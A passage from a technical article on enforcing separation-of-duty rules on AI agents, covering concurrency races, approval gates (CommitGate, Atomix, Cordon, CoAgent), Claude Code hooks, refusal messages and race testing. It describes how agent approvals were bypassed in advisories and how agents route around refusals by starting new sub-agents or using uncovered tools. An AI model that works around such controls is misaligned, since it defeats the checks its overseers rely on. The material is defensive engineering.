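The 17 advisories that Santos-Grueiro collected concern Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five of them, something changed after the approval, but the product still accepted the old approval. For example, OpenClaw would run a script that a user had approved even if somebody had since rewritten it. In the other 12, nothing changed, but the approval never covered what the product did. Cursor, for instance, showed the user a command but hid some of its arguments.

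Locks and rechecks could help with the first five. The other 12 needed a precise record of what the person had approved, so a log entry for a bank change should include the new account number. The sample can't show how common such flaws are, because 13 of the 17 concern OpenClaw and the selection rules allowed only flaws that involved approvals.

#### Tests and added delay

Santos-Grueiro compared four defences on three small systems. Each defence faced 12 authorized and 12 unauthorized actions:

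| Defence | Authorized actions completed | Unauthorized effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 |
| Recheck of the resource before the write | 12 | 9 |
| Full check in the same step as the write | 12 | 0 |
| CommitGate, then the same full check | 12 | 0 |

CommitGate made no difference to safety when the service performed the full check itself. Its advantage is that several services can share the same 227-line module for evaluating evidence.

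A further 300 runs used separate services for approvals and tickets. Rereading both services before the write stopped every action whose approval had already been withdrawn, but none whose approval was withdrawn after the reread. CommitGate with a reservation stopped both kinds of action. In all these runs, the withdrawal came before the approval service issued the reservation. Santos-Grueiro tested later withdrawals only with a simulated clock.

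Another experiment used five models with LangChain's standard approval feature. In 23 runs, the basis for an approval no longer held by the time LangChain resumed the call. LangChain applied all 28 affected writes, while CommitGate refused all 28 in matching runs.

CommitGate added an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the initial check, and less than one millisecond to a complete process of 47 to 57 milliseconds. The comparison system also issued and consumed reservations, so these figures don't include the time that reservations take. Very short reservations can expire before use. When 16 workers shared one client program, almost no requests finished before their reservations expired at 100 milliseconds. Giving each worker its own client program raised the share that finished in time to about 95%, provided the workers acted on different targets.

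### Delaying effects

Other systems reduce the need for recovery by delaying effects. Atomix runs reversible actions, such as a refundable hotel booking, immediately and tries to undo them if the task fails. It holds irreversible actions, such as sending an email, until the task is ready to commit. Meanwhile, the agent receives a message that the action is queued.

To order competing work, Atomix gives each piece of work a number and tracks how far the earlier work on each resource has finished. A task $T$ with number $e(T)$ may commit only when

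$$\text{frontier}(r)\ge e(T)$$

for every resource $r$ that it reads or changes. The frontier reaches $e(T)$ once all lower-numbered work on that resource has finished. Atomix also restarts a task if data it has read have changed since.

Suppose A's bank change is number 1, B's payment is number 2, and both declare `duty:payables:311` as a resource. B waits for A to finish, then restarts because the history has changed. Atomix doesn't evaluate the duty-conflict rule itself, so the company must supply a check that refuses the payment on the second attempt. In a test by Mohammadi and colleagues, Atomix committed all 22 invalid actions without such a check and none with it. When they declared resources too narrowly, 66 of 200 trials broke a rule. Atomix therefore depends on complete resource declarations, as conflict keys do.

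Another test used 500 tasks that ended in an email and should have failed. Atomix sent none of the emails, while a system that acted first and compensated later sent 400. Both delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of valid tasks.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes a task's local changes in a temporary copy, holds all its outside actions in an outbox, and examines the whole task before releasing anything. It can therefore catch problems that arise only from a combination of calls, as when an agent reads a secret, summarizes it and posts the summary. In 45 risky workflows built for the test, Cordon stopped every harmful effect before it happened, while defences modelled on existing products stopped 14. When a reviewer approved every request, the average task took 31.4 seconds, compared with 25.6 seconds without Cordon.

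If one task both changes vendor 311's bank details and approves a payment, Cordon could reject the pair before either action takes effect, provided it had the separation-of-duty rule. If the two actions run as separate tasks, examining each task alone isn't enough. The check must also read the shared decision log and reserve the duty there.

Even when effects are delayed, neither system can release them to several outside services as a single step, so one may succeed and the next fail. Atomix records this as a partial commit. After a crash, Cordon doesn't resend a request without evidence that the first attempt failed. Agents also can't use an action's result while the action is still in the outbox.

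### Does compensation cure a breach?

Compensation means undoing an effect with a second action, such as restoring vendor 311's old account number. This may prevent a loss if the money hasn't left, but it doesn't cure the breach, because Payables has still performed both duties.

The effect may also have consequences before anyone undoes it, because Atomix lets other people and programs see a reversible change before the task commits. If the payment system reads the new account number during that time, restoring the old one won't bring back the money. For this rule, it is misleading for a developer to label a bank change "reversible" because the old number is easy to restore. The engine must reserve the duty before the change takes effect.

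Compensation can still limit the damage. If both calls have gone through, the company should stop the payment and check the account number with the vendor. Somebody independent of payables should do this, because payables may still be acting on the same false information. The company should keep both original entries in the log and record the correction as a new action.

### When the outside service offers little help

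What the company can do after a lost reply depends on the features of the outside service:

| The service offers | What the company can do |
|---|---|
| Idempotency keys, reliable lookup and permanent cancellation | Send the request again, or cancel it and release the duty |
| Idempotency keys only | Send the request again while the service still keeps the key |
| Conditional writes only | Repeat a change to an existing record, with the same condition |
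| Neither keys nor conditional writes | Send nothing more until a person finds out what happened |

A conditional write takes effect only if the record is still at a stated version. If a request and its repeat both require version 7, the first to arrive creates version 8 and the service rejects the other. This prevents a repeated request from changing an existing record twice, but not from creating a second payment. It also can't enforce a rule that depends on data stored elsewhere.

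The company can still prevent the forbidden pair without either feature, as long as payables can reach the service only through the engine. The engine reserves the duty, records the request as "in flight" and sends it once. If no reply arrives, the engine keeps the reservation and doesn't resend the request. Tong and colleagues have the same rule for services that lack the features AID-Guard needs for recovery.

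The company can't guarantee that the payment happens exactly once. If the engine doesn't retry, the payment may never happen, and if it does, the payment may happen twice. The engine also can't prevent the service's data from changing between its last check and the payment. For example, another user could change the payee on the service's website in that interval.

A person can look for the payment on the bank statement, which is easier if the request included the log's identifier as a payment reference. But an absent payment may still be on its way, so the person must wait longer than any request could be delayed, or get the service to confirm that it has discarded the request. If it's still unclear whether the payment will go through or already has, the safest course is to treat the duty as performed. Payables then can't change vendor 311's bank details, but treasury still can. Whether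 to pay the invoice again is a separate decision, because paying it through treasury could still pay the vendor twice.

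## Choosing which conflicting call goes ahead and what the agent is told

With any of these methods, only one of A's and B's calls can go through. Policy-state serializability allows either result, but the company may prefer one. If A's bank change goes through, somebody other than payables must approve the payment. If B's payment goes through, the money may go to an account that the vendor has already closed, and somebody else must change the bank details.

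### Four ways to choose

| Method | What happens to A's and B's calls | Consequence for the company |
|---|---|---|
| First to commit | The faster call succeeds | A few milliseconds decide which job another principal has to take over |
| Fixed priority | The bank change succeeds if both calls are waiting | No payment goes to the old account, but every payment has to wait briefly |
| Refuse both | Neither succeeds | The vendor keeps its old details and goes unpaid until somebody steps in |
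| Refer to a person | Both wait for a manager | The manager can look into the requests, but the work may stop for hours |

A lock or a uniqueness constraint naturally lets the first call to commit go ahead, which works well when another principal can easily do the other job.

A fixed priority helps only while both calls are pending. If B's payment commits before A's bank change request arrives, the engine can't undo the payment. To give bank changes priority, the engine would have to hold every payment for a second or two in case a bank change follows.

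Refusing both calls prevents the forbidden pair but violates policy-state serializability, as noted earlier. A and B can also collide again if they both retry after the same delay. Refusing both makes more sense for a company that sees near-simultaneous requests for both duties as a sign of manipulation. That company should add a rule that suspends payables' work on the vendor, so that the refusals follow from the rules.

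A manager who sees both requests together might notice that the letter with the new account number arrived just before a large payment. The manager can approve one request for payables and pass the other to treasury, but must not be able to approve both for payables, so the engine should run its usual check after the manager chooses.

### When nobody is left to finish the job

First to commit can also leave a job that nobody may finish. Suppose a smaller company gives its two principals these permissions:

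| Step | Payables | Treasury |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Change the vendor's bank details | yes | yes |
| 2. Approve the payment | yes | no |
| 3. Return the invoice to the vendor | yes | no |

In an example workflow, one agent changes the bank details, and then an agent either approves the payment or returns the invoice. The duty-conflict rule forbids the same principal from both changing the bank details and approving the payment. Payables and treasury both ask to change the bank details, and payables goes first. The rule now prevents payables from approving the payment, and treasury has no permission to approve it. Payables can only return the invoice, even though nothing is wrong with it.

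The example follows one by Basin, Burri and Karjoth (2011), in *Obstruction-Free Authorization Enforcement*, who call this situation an *obstruction*. Let $i$ be the list of steps so far, with the user who did each one. Then $i$ is obstructed if the process offers some next step $t$, but

$$\text{for every user } u,\ \text{adding } (t,u) \text{ to } i \text{ breaks a rule.}$$

This is broader than a deadlock, because the job can still end with step 3, but the company has lost an option its process was supposed to offer.

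The remedy is to refuse payables at step 1, even though no rule forbids that step by itself. Treasury changes the bank details instead, and payables can then approve the payment or return the invoice. In general, Basin and colleagues require that every permitted run obeys the rules, and that the process still offers the same steps and choices as it would without the rules.

With two principals and three steps, the engine can try all eight ways of assigning the work. Larger processes are harder. Basin and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, since it includes graph colouring, in which every point on a graph needs a different colour from its neighbours. Here the points are steps, the colours are users, and a line joins any two steps that need different users. The running time of their exact method grows doubly exponentially with the number of users and rules.

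They also give an approximate method that picks one user for each step in advance. Any assignment it finds is safe, but it may find none even when a more flexible scheme would work. A faster version performs well when there are many users and permissions are spread evenly among them. A company could do the same when an invoice arrives, assigning the bank change to the treasury agent and the payment to the payables agent before either starts work.

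In *A Reference Monitor for Workflow Systems with Constrained Task Execution*, Crampton also builds a look-ahead into the enforcement system. His algorithm checks whether authorized users can be assigned to the steps in a way that satisfies all the rules.

The look-ahead can also have a race condition. One of Basin and colleagues' examples is a five-step process for valuing the collateral on a loan. Only Alice and Dave may do the last step, and neither may do it after doing any of the first four. Alice asks to do the first step and Dave the third, which are on branches that can run in parallel. Allowing one request would leave one person for the last step, but allowing both would leave nobody. If the engine checks both requests before recording either, it will allow both. The look-ahead therefore needs a conflict key for the whole case, such as `case:invoice-88`, as well as the key for the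 duty.

The company should also write the look-ahead into its rules. Otherwise, refusing the payables call at step 1 would violate policy-state serializability, because the duty-conflict rule alone would allow it. The engine should repeat the look-ahead if permissions change, or if restoring or forking an agent changes which steps remain.

Basin and colleagues mention that the company could instead enforce the rules and tolerate some obstructions. It can still use their analysis to identify in advance steps that nobody may be able to perform.

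### Several calls in one model turn

When a model writes several calls in one response, the runtime has all of them before it starts any. It can use this to apply a fixed priority without making payments wait:

```
begin transaction
    lock all the conflict keys in the batch, in sorted order
    put the calls in order of priority
    for each call:
        check the history and the calls already allowed in this batch
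        record "deny", or record "allow" with a reservation
commit
run the allowed calls
```

The check must include calls already allowed in the batch, or the bank change and the payment will both pass.

The order matters more in larger batches. Suppose a model issues one call to change vendor 311's bank details and five calls to pay that vendor. If the engine checks the bank change first, it refuses all five payments, but if it checks the payments first, it refuses only the bank change. More calls go through in the second order, but the five payments may go to the wrong account.

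The runtime can also run the calls one at a time, checking each just before it runs. Restate, a system that lets interrupted programs resume from a journal, does this with agents built on OpenAI Agents, Google ADK, Pydantic AI and LangChain. According to Restate's *Parallel Tool Calls*, parallel calls could replay in a different order after a failure. The model still writes all its calls at once, so running them one at a time needs no extra model responses.

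With parallel calls switched off, the model writes one call, receives the result and then writes the next. This takes an extra model response for each call, but the model can take a refusal into account before planning anything else. Restate requires this setting for agents built with Vercel's AI SDK.

Restate suggests that developers who still want parallel work put it inside a single tool. This is risky for a duty-conflict rule if the engine checks only the outer call. A tool called `process_invoice` could change the bank details and approve the payment in a single call, so the engine has to check the operations inside it.

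None of these options prevents A's and B's calls from running at the same time, because the two sub-agents write their calls in separate responses. The company still needs a lock, constraint or validation step that covers both sub-agents' calls.

### What current frameworks support

Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, runs all the calls from one turn in parallel by default and offers a sequential mode. A developer can attach *hooks*, pieces of code that run at set points in the agent's loop. One hook can block the whole batch before any call starts, and in the Python version another can block a single call. In parallel mode, events from different tools may interleave, so a check in the single-call hook may not run alone.

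Anthropic's Agent SDK, which lets developers build on Claude Code, is more cautious. According to *How the agent loop works*, read-only tools can run in parallel, while tools that change something run in sequence. Custom tools also run in sequence unless the developer marks them as read-only. If somebody marks a payment tool as read-only to make it faster, its calls can run in parallel, without that protection. Anthropic warns that programs shouldn't rely on these markings for security decisions.

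Sub-agents trigger the same hooks as the main agent, so checks on A's and B's calls can overlap. According to Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks*, all the hooks for a single call also run in parallel and in no fixed order. One refusal is enough to block the call. One hook might therefore allow the bank change and reserve the duty while another refuses the call because the account number is invalid, leaving the duty reserved for a call that was blocked.

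Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes several other behaviours that could catch out a company enforcing a duty-conflict rule:

- A hook can answer "defer" to pause a call until an outside program has collected an answer. If the model makes several calls in the turn, Claude Code ignores this answer and sends the call through its normal permission checks. A payment in the same response could therefore cancel the pause on a bank change.
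- The hook that receives a whole batch runs only after all the calls have finished. It can stop the agent's next step but can't prevent the forbidden pair.
- If a hook written as an external command crashes or times out, Claude Code usually carries out the action anyway. Since version 2.1.295, a developer can set `onFailure` to "block" to prevent this.

The final check is therefore safest in the component that holds the payment system's credentials. A hook can run the same check earlier to save the agent some work, but only that component should make the reservation.

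### What a refused agent should receive

An agent that receives only "permission denied" can't tell whether to wait, try again or give up. Anthropic notes that Claude typically tries a different approach after a refusal or reports that it couldn't proceed. For a duty-conflict rule, the different approach might be to start another sub-agent and ask it to approve the payment. A better refusal names the rule and a legitimate way forward:

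```
decision    deny
rule        whoever changes a vendor's bank details may not
            approve a payment to that vendor
reason      payables changed vendor 311's bank details (entry 1)
retry       no use, for any agent acting for payables
next step   treasury can review payment 88 through the hand-off queue
```

The advice on retrying depends on the cause:

| Cause of the refusal | Could payables succeed later? | What the agent should do |
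|---|---|---|
| Payables has performed the other duty | No | Hand the step to treasury |
| Payables has reserved the other duty | Yes, if the reservation ends without an effect | Wait for the outcome or hand over the step |
| The step would leave a later one that nobody may do | Only if permissions change | Leave the step to another principal |
| A lock was busy or a transaction failed | Yes | Try again later, if the engine's own retries have failed |

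When a Claude Code hook refuses an action, the model receives the hook's reason. The model can also be told through a setting that it may retry, but only after refusals by Claude Code's automatic permission mode, so a duty-conflict hook has to put its advice in the reason. For other text that hooks add to the conversation, Anthropic recommends statements of fact, because text that looks like a system command can trigger the model's defences against malicious instructions. A refusal reason such as "Treasury can review payment 88" is therefore probably better than "Send payment 88 to treasury now".

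The message should contain only what the agent needs. If a forged letter has misled payables, a detailed refusal could help the attacker choose the next target. Treasury should open the invoice and the vendor's record itself instead of relying on payables' summary, so its check is independent.

#### Retries and new sub-agents

Some agents will keep retrying regardless of the refusal message. Retries don't break the rule if the engine checks each new request in full, but they waste model time and fill the log. The harness could stop the work after, say, three refusals and alert a person. It should count refusals for each combination of principal, action and vendor, because a per-agent count would restart at zero with every new sub-agent.

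The engine must also trace a new sub-agent's calls back to payables. Claude Code gives the hook an identifier for the sub-agent, but the company needs a trusted record of who started each sub-agent so the hook can look up the principal.

### CoAgent: letting agents repair their own plans

*CoAgent* (June 2026) notifies agents when their work conflicts and lets them correct their own plans, rather than blocking or restarting them. Each agent gets a rank when it starts, and the final result should be the same as if the agents had run one at a time in rank order.

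The agents run at the same time, and CoAgent handles their reads and writes as follows:

1. When an agent reads something, it gets a version that leaves out changes by later-ranked agents.
2. If an earlier-ranked agent then changes what it has read, the agent receives a notification. It decides whether the change matters and corrects only the steps that depend on it.
3. If two writes happen in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes the later-ranked one, using a reverse action prepared in advance, and puts the writes in the right order.
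4. Actions that nobody can undo, such as payments and emails, wait until all earlier-ranked agents have committed.

The ranks prevent endless corrections. Suppose one agent has to set $x$ to half of $y$, and another has to set $y$ to half of $x$. If each received a notification whenever the other changed its value, they would keep recalculating forever. With ranks, only the later agent has to adjust.

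The ten workloads were pairs of tasks from office work and the repair of computing clusters. The researchers wrote the second task in each pair by hand to conflict with the first, and ran each pair ten times under each method. CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after the other and used 1.15 times as many tokens. Its correctness was within about 5% of that of running the agents in turn, whereas only 13% of trials ended correctly without coordination. In five of the 100 trials, an agent received a notification but misjudged whether it mattered. The agents used the cheap model DeepSeek V4 Flash, and a stronger model might make fewer mistakes.

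In one test, an agent replaced a faulty software image in a cluster while another was building a test copy of a service from that image. After the notification, the second agent changed one setting and kept the rest of its work. The repair was complete 6.4 seconds after the first agent's change, compared with about 29 seconds when optimistic validation made the second agent start again.

For shared documents or code, a 5% shortfall may be acceptable in exchange for the extra speed, since a reviewer or a test can catch the error later. But a separation-of-duty rule has to hold every time, and a later correction doesn't undo a breach. If a company had one conflicting pair of calls a week and 5% of those pairs got through, it would have two or three breaches a year.

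A better model wouldn't solve the problem. CoAgent's proof assumes that an agent judges each notification correctly, but companies separate duties because the person or program doing the work may be mistaken or dishonest. An agent that believes a forged letter could dismiss a notification about the change of bank account. The proof also covers only the state after all agents have finished and dealt with their notifications, so the payment system could read a wrong account number before then.

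CoAgent also has no duty-conflict rule to enforce. If one agent changed vendor 311's bank details and another then approved a payment, both acting for payables, CoAgent would accept the result as a valid ordering of the two actions. Its definition of correctness covers independent agents working side by side and excludes sub-agents of the same parent, such as A and B.

A company could still use CoAgent to coordinate the agents' other work and have a separate engine check the separation-of-duty rules atomically before any action takes effect. When the engine rejects B's payment, B could repair its plan in the same way, keeping the invoice checks it has already done and handing only the approval to treasury.

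## Testing the guarantee and measuring what it costs

An ordinary test of the engine provides little evidence about the race, because it sends either one call at a time or two calls that may not overlap. To get useful evidence, a company has to cause the race on purpose.

### Forcing the race

A test that simply starts A's and B's calls together can pass even when the code does nothing to prevent the race. ploeh blog's *testing races with a synchronizing decorator* (2025) demonstrates this with a restaurant that has room for only one of two bookings. The test slows down the database calls so that the bookings should overlap. Without any protection in the code, the test still passed sometimes when the second booking started 300 milliseconds late, and always when it started a second late. A busy machine can cause delays like these.

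The remedy is to pause each call just after it has read the history and release both only when both have read. *Making race condition tests deterministic with Concurrent::CyclicBarrier and seam* describes how the software firm Arkency did this to find out whether some order-splitting code needed its lock. Arkency used a *barrier*, an object that makes threads wait until a set number of them arrive. The race didn't occur when the barrier was at the start of each thread, but when it was just after the read, with no lock, two orders received the same items. The test replaced only the object that does the reading, so the production code didn't change.

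For vendor 311, the test could look like this:

```
create a new vendor with an empty history
wrap the engine's "read history" function:
    result = the real read
    wait until both calls get here, or until 1 second passes
    return result
send A's bank change and B's payment approval together
expect: one "allow", and one "deny" that names the duty-conflict rule
expect: one effect, and a log entry for each call
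```

The time limit keeps the test from hanging when the engine prevents the race with an exclusive lock. In that case, A's call reads the history and waits at the barrier for B's call, which can't read the history until A's call releases the lock.

The company should also run the test with the lock switched off and confirm that it fails. If the test still passes, it never triggered the race condition.

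An extra read of the history may spoil the test by opening the barrier too early, and a cache may stop B's read from reaching the barrier. Data left over from earlier trials can also cause false failures. A reader of the ploeh blog suggested a tool that runs random operations in parallel and looks for a one-at-a-time order with the same result. When the blog's author tried it, the tool reported a failure in correct code, probably because earlier trials had already filled the restaurant in the example. In the separation-of-duty test, using a new vendor for each trial avoids this problem.

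The right place for the pause depends on the engine's design. Zheng and colleagues made the competing change between the read and the write when they tested transactions, but between the permission and the write when a separate service gave the permission. If a lock blocked the competing change for 250 milliseconds, they recorded that it had not occurred within the intended interval.

PostgreSQL's developers have a tool for testing the database side, described in *Isolation tests*. A test file lists the steps of each session, and the tool can run them in every possible order. If A and B each read the history, record a decision and commit, there are 20 orders. Without protection, both calls pass in 18 of them, all except the two in which one call commits before the other reads.

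When a step may have to wait for a lock, the tester must list by hand the orders in which the steps can run. The tool detects only waits on the database's own locks, so it can't test a lock in the engine's memory.

### Load, crashes and lost replies

The forced test covers a gap that somebody already suspects, and a load test can find others. The company could send several hundred calls from payables about one new vendor, half of them bank changes and half payment approvals, spread over all its decision servers. The engine passes if the log shows at least one allowed call and all the allowed calls are of the same kind. Without the first condition, an engine that refused everything would pass.

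The next step is to repeat the test with faults:

| Fault | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The engine crashes before it commits | The log has no entry, and a repeated request gets a new check |
| The engine crashes after it commits but before it replies | A repeated request gets the recorded decision and causes no second effect |
| The outside service's reply gets lost | The outcome is "unknown", and the other duty stays barred |
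| A process freezes until its lease expires | The database refuses the late write |
| A retry has the same identifier but different arguments | The engine rejects it |

The test procedure should include faults because they can expose isolation errors. In *Elle*, Kingsbury and Alvaro (2020) present a program that searches records of database transactions for these errors. They found errors in all four databases they tested. In YugabyteDB, the errors appeared when its master servers crashed, paused or became unreachable.

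TiDB's errors occurred even without faults. When two transactions conflicted, TiDB automatically reapplied the losing transaction's writes and ignored the conflict, as an engine does if it retries without repeating its check. Its `SELECT ... FOR UPDATE` also couldn't lock a row that didn't exist yet.

A load test that finds no violations only puts an upper limit on how often the race shows up. If each trial has a chance $q$ of exposing the race, $n$ independent trials all miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$. After $n$ clean trials, the 95% upper limit on $q$ is therefore about $3/n$. For example, 3,000 clean trials give a limit of about 0.1%, which applies only under the same load and timing.

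### Checking the log afterwards

The simplest check looks for forbidden pairs:

```
SELECT a.principal, a.vendor, a.entry, b.entry
FROM decision_log a JOIN decision_log b USING (principal, vendor)
WHERE a.action = 'change bank details' AND a.decision = 'allow'
  AND b.action = 'approve payment'     AND b.decision = 'allow'
  AND a.outcome <> 'no effect'         AND b.outcome <> 'no effect';
```

The query should return nothing. It includes actions whose outcome is "in flight" or "unknown", because those may still take effect. It can't find wrong denials, so the tester also needs to look for a serial order that would produce the same decisions.

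A program can first try the order recorded in the log. For each conflict key, it goes through the entries in that order, applies the recorded version of the rule to the history up to that point, and compares the result with the recorded decision. If calls use several keys, the program must also confirm that the separate sequences fit into one overall order consistent with real time.

If an entry doesn't match, a different order of overlapping calls may still fit the log. Trying every order soon becomes impractical. Knossos, an older checker that works this way, usually couldn't check 5,000 transactions from 40 or more concurrent processes within 100 seconds.

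Elle avoids this search by making the data reveal the order. In its most precise tests, each write appends a unique item to a list, and each read returns the whole list. Suppose the test keeps payables' duties for vendor 311 in such a list:

```
A:             reads [ ],  appends "bank change"
B:             reads [ ],  appends "payment"
A later read:  [ "bank change", "payment" ]
```

Transaction A must come before transaction B because A's item is first in the list, but B must also come before A because B read the list before it contained A's item. Elle represents each of these constraints as an arrow in a graph and searches for cycles. The cycle between A and B proves that no serial order exists, and Elle prints the reason for each arrow.

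Elle can also add an arrow whenever one transaction finished before another began, which exposes reads from a lagging copy. If a reply gets lost, Elle treats the transaction as undecided unless a later read contains the item it wrote. Elle can check hundreds of thousands of transactions in tens of seconds. A circle it reports is a real violation, unless the database has worse faults, such as reading cancelled writes. Elle may still miss violations that no read revealed.

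The decision log described earlier supports a similar check. Each key's entries form a list, and the "history read" field shows how much of the list the engine used. An auditor can search for any "allow" that the engine issued without reading an earlier "allow" under the same key, as happened with entry 2 in the faulty run for vendor 311. An engine that uses optimistic validation should record the last entry its final check covered, or harmless calls will look suspicious.

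Elle doesn't handle searches such as "any action by payables on vendor 311", so the test has to read the list by its name. *Making Transaction Isolation Checking Practical* (Zhang, Mu and Tan, 2026) presents Boomslang, a checker that does handle range queries. This matters when a rule depends on a search finding nothing. An item may be missing from the results because nobody inserted it, somebody deleted it, or the database wrongly skipped it. Boomslang turns these possibilities into logical constraints, and a solver finds either a valid order of transactions or a counterexample. Some records take too long to solve, and Boomslang works on key-value stores, not full SQL.

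Even a perfect log shows only that the race didn't happen during that run. *Augur* (Geng, Charlton and colleagues, 2026) starts from a correct run and predicts faulty ones that the same transactions could produce. In its example, Alice gets a shop's last item and Bob doesn't, but Augur predicts a run in which both get it. The formal definition of Read Committed permits that run, although PostgreSQL would recheck the quantity and reject Bob's order. A tester should therefore try to reproduce each prediction on the real database.

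Augur also found several possible violations in Spree, the one shop program in which Warszawski and Bailis had confirmed no vulnerability. Not every such violation does harm, but the result suggests that a single method can miss a lot. Augur can't analyse very long runs, so Geng and colleagues recommend giving it short stretches.

### Effects that bypass the log

All these log checks can pass even when the rule is broken, because a direct write to the vendors table leaves no entry in the decision log. Elle has the same weakness because it relies on a record of every transaction. It would detect an unknown item in a list, but a direct write adds nothing to the list.

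The company therefore needs a second record that doesn't depend on the engine. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, a database trigger recorded every write to the main table, including the old row, the new row and who made the change. A separate program then checked the writes against its own table of requirements, so a mistake in the protective code didn't automatically reappear in the checker.

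An accounts-payable department can compare the log with the vendors table and the bank statements. A new account number without a log entry suggests a bypass. An entry marked "done" without a matching change or payment suggests a false record, which may be barring payables from a duty for no reason.

A test can also check whether agents can bypass the engine. Santos-Grueiro let five models choose their own tools for ticket tasks and confirmed that the protective layers intercepted all 131 attempted writes, including some made through a tool that the approval settings didn't cover.

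### What an auditor should ask to see

| Evidence | Fault that it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The forced test, with the lock on and off | A test that never reaches the race |
| Every program, script and account that can perform either duty | A route around the engine |
| The rule, the conflict key and the history search, side by side | Three different ideas of who the principal is |
| A few decisions, worked out again from their log entries | Missing rule versions or missing records of what the engine read |
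| A comparison of the log with bank statements and the vendors table | Effects without entries |
| Old "in flight" and "unknown" outcomes, and how people settled them | Duties released on a guess |
| The source of any version number used in a check | Numbers that the model made up |
| The engine's response when it can't reach the log | Calls that go through without a check |

The auditor, not the company, should choose which decisions to recompute. MasuGate makes this easier because it stores the policy version, the facts read, the decision and the effect together. When Peng and Wu added a rule about risk scores, the scores appeared in these records automatically.

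The question about version numbers comes from an experiment by Zheng and colleagues. They let models state which version of a record their action relied on, and the database applied the action only if that version was still current. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different number from the one it had seen. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the version created by the competing change, so the check passed. Across three models, 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe write, but none did when the runtime supplied the number from its own record of the read.

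### The throughput ceiling for one key

Suppose each call holds its conflict key for $h$ seconds. Calls with the same key can't overlap, so $n$ calls take at least $nh$ seconds, and the key admits at most

$$\frac{n}{nh}=\frac{1}{h}$$

calls per second. Faster processors raise this ceiling only if they shorten $h$.

| Work done while holding the key | $h$ | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Check, record and apply a local change | 12 ms | 83 per second |
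| Wait for a tool call | 2 s | 0.5 per second |
| Wait for a person's approval | 30 min | 2 per hour |

With a reservation, the approval no longer limits throughput, because the engine holds the key only during two short transactions. If each takes 12 milliseconds, the maximum is about 42 complete actions per second.

Calls start to queue well below the ceiling. If they arrive at random at a rate $\lambda$ and each holds the key for the same time, the average wait is

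$$\frac{\rho h}{2(1-\rho)}, \qquad \rho=\lambda h.$$

With $h$ = 12 milliseconds, the wait averages about 6 milliseconds at 40 calls a second and 54 milliseconds at 75 calls a second. The wait grows about tenfold even though the call rate less than doubles.

Separate keys multiply the total. Sixteen keys can admit up to $16/h$ calls per second, or 1,333 when $h$ is 12 milliseconds, provided the calls are spread evenly and the database can keep up. If a share $p$ of all calls needs the busiest key, that key limits the total rate $X$, because $pX$ can't exceed $1/h$:

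$$X \le \frac{1}{ph}.$$

| Share of calls that need the busiest key | Highest total rate, $h$ = 12 ms |
|---|---|
| 1 in 16 | 1,333 per second |
| 1 in 4 | 333 per second |
| 1 in 2 | 167 per second |
| All | 83 per second |

If half the calls need the same key, the total can't exceed 167, however many other keys there are. Payables could easily have this problem, because all its payment approvals share the key for the monthly limit. If the company divides the limit among the sub-agents in advance, each share can have its own key.

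### When optimistic validation wastes more work

Under a lock, a call does its work only once, but under optimistic validation it may have to repeat the work. If conflicting changes commit at random at a rate $\lambda$ and an attempt takes $w$ seconds, the attempt survives with probability $e^{-\lambda w}$. The call then needs $e^{\lambda w}$ attempts on average, and the wasted time is

$$w\left(e^{\lambda w}-1\right).$$

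If one conflicting change occurs every ten seconds and each attempt consists only of the engine's 12-millisecond check, about one call in 830 needs a second attempt, and the waste is negligible. If each attempt also repeats a ten-second model call, each success requires an average of 1.7 extra model calls, all of which the company pays for. With one conflicting change an hour, the extra cost falls to about 0.3%.

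The better remedy for the ten-second attempt is to keep the model call out of the retry. B's request to pay vendor 311 stays the same when the history changes, so the engine can apply the rule again by itself, and the model needs to act only if the new answer is "deny". Locking the key during the model call would work poorly, because it would limit the key to one call every ten seconds.

Some checks also fail unnecessarily. For example, Payables may approve another payment to vendor 311, which changes the history but not the answer to B's request. Zheng and colleagues measured how often different checks stop an action after a harmless change. A check for any change stopped every action, and a check of the record's version stopped 80%. A check of the safety condition itself stopped none, although it protected only against the dangers that the people who wrote it had listed.

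These checks take very little time compared with a model call. The version check took a median of 0.10 milliseconds and the safety condition 0.19. PostgreSQL's Serializable level took 0.68 milliseconds, and in these forced races it had to retry every time the competing change touched the same row.

### MasuGate against a global lock

Peng and Wu measured how much keyed locks help. In each run, 32 clients made 512 transfers, using 16 conflict keys. Two random transfers had different keys about 94% of the time. All transfers were within their limits and none needed approval. Peng and Wu also added up to 10 milliseconds of simulated work between the check and the effect. The figures are averages over five runs:

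| Method | No added work | 10 ms of added work |
|---|---|---|
| One global lock | about 102 transfers/s | 52.7 transfers/s |
| MasuGate with keyed locks | 88.9 transfers/s | 86.4 transfers/s |
| MasuGate compared with the global lock | 0.87 times | 1.64 times |

With no added work, MasuGate was slower than the single global lock because it has to work out each call's keys and take a lock for each key. The calls are also so short that waiting for the global lock takes little time.

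The result reverses because the global lock makes every call wait for the added work of every other call. The transfer rate under the global lock implies that the time each transfer held the lock rose from about 9.8 to 19 milliseconds, an increase close to the 10 milliseconds of work that Peng and Wu added. In MasuGate, transfers with different keys did the added work at the same time, so the rate hardly fell. On these figures, the two methods would be about equal with 1.5 milliseconds of added work.

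The 16 keys probably did not limit MasuGate's throughput. If each call held its key for 19 milliseconds, 16 keys could admit about 840 transfers a second, nearly ten times the measured rate. Peng and Wu attribute the low absolute rates to overhead that all the methods shared, such as Python code, database sessions and writing records. A hand-written transaction with the same keys reached 88.8 transfers a second with no added work, so keeping the rules in a separate policy barely slowed the system.

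The case for keyed locks therefore rests on slow work inside the lock, and moving that work outside may be simpler.

### Strict and approximate spending limits

Some systems accept a small error in return for speed. Microsoft describes one, TokenOps, which limits what a single agent run may spend on model calls. In strict mode, it reads the run's spending from a shared store before every call, which adds a network round trip, and it blocks the call if the read fails. By default, it instead reads a local copy and updates the shared store just after the call, so the copy may be slightly out of date.

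An early version kept a separate counter in each process. Two agents shared a run with a $2 budget, but each counter started at zero, so together they could spend $4. The developers fixed this with one shared record of spending.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending and links 11 incidents to a race between sub-agents that share a budget. When Khan reproduced the race, an unprotected counter allowed overspending in all 30 runs, while a properly locked counter never allowed it.

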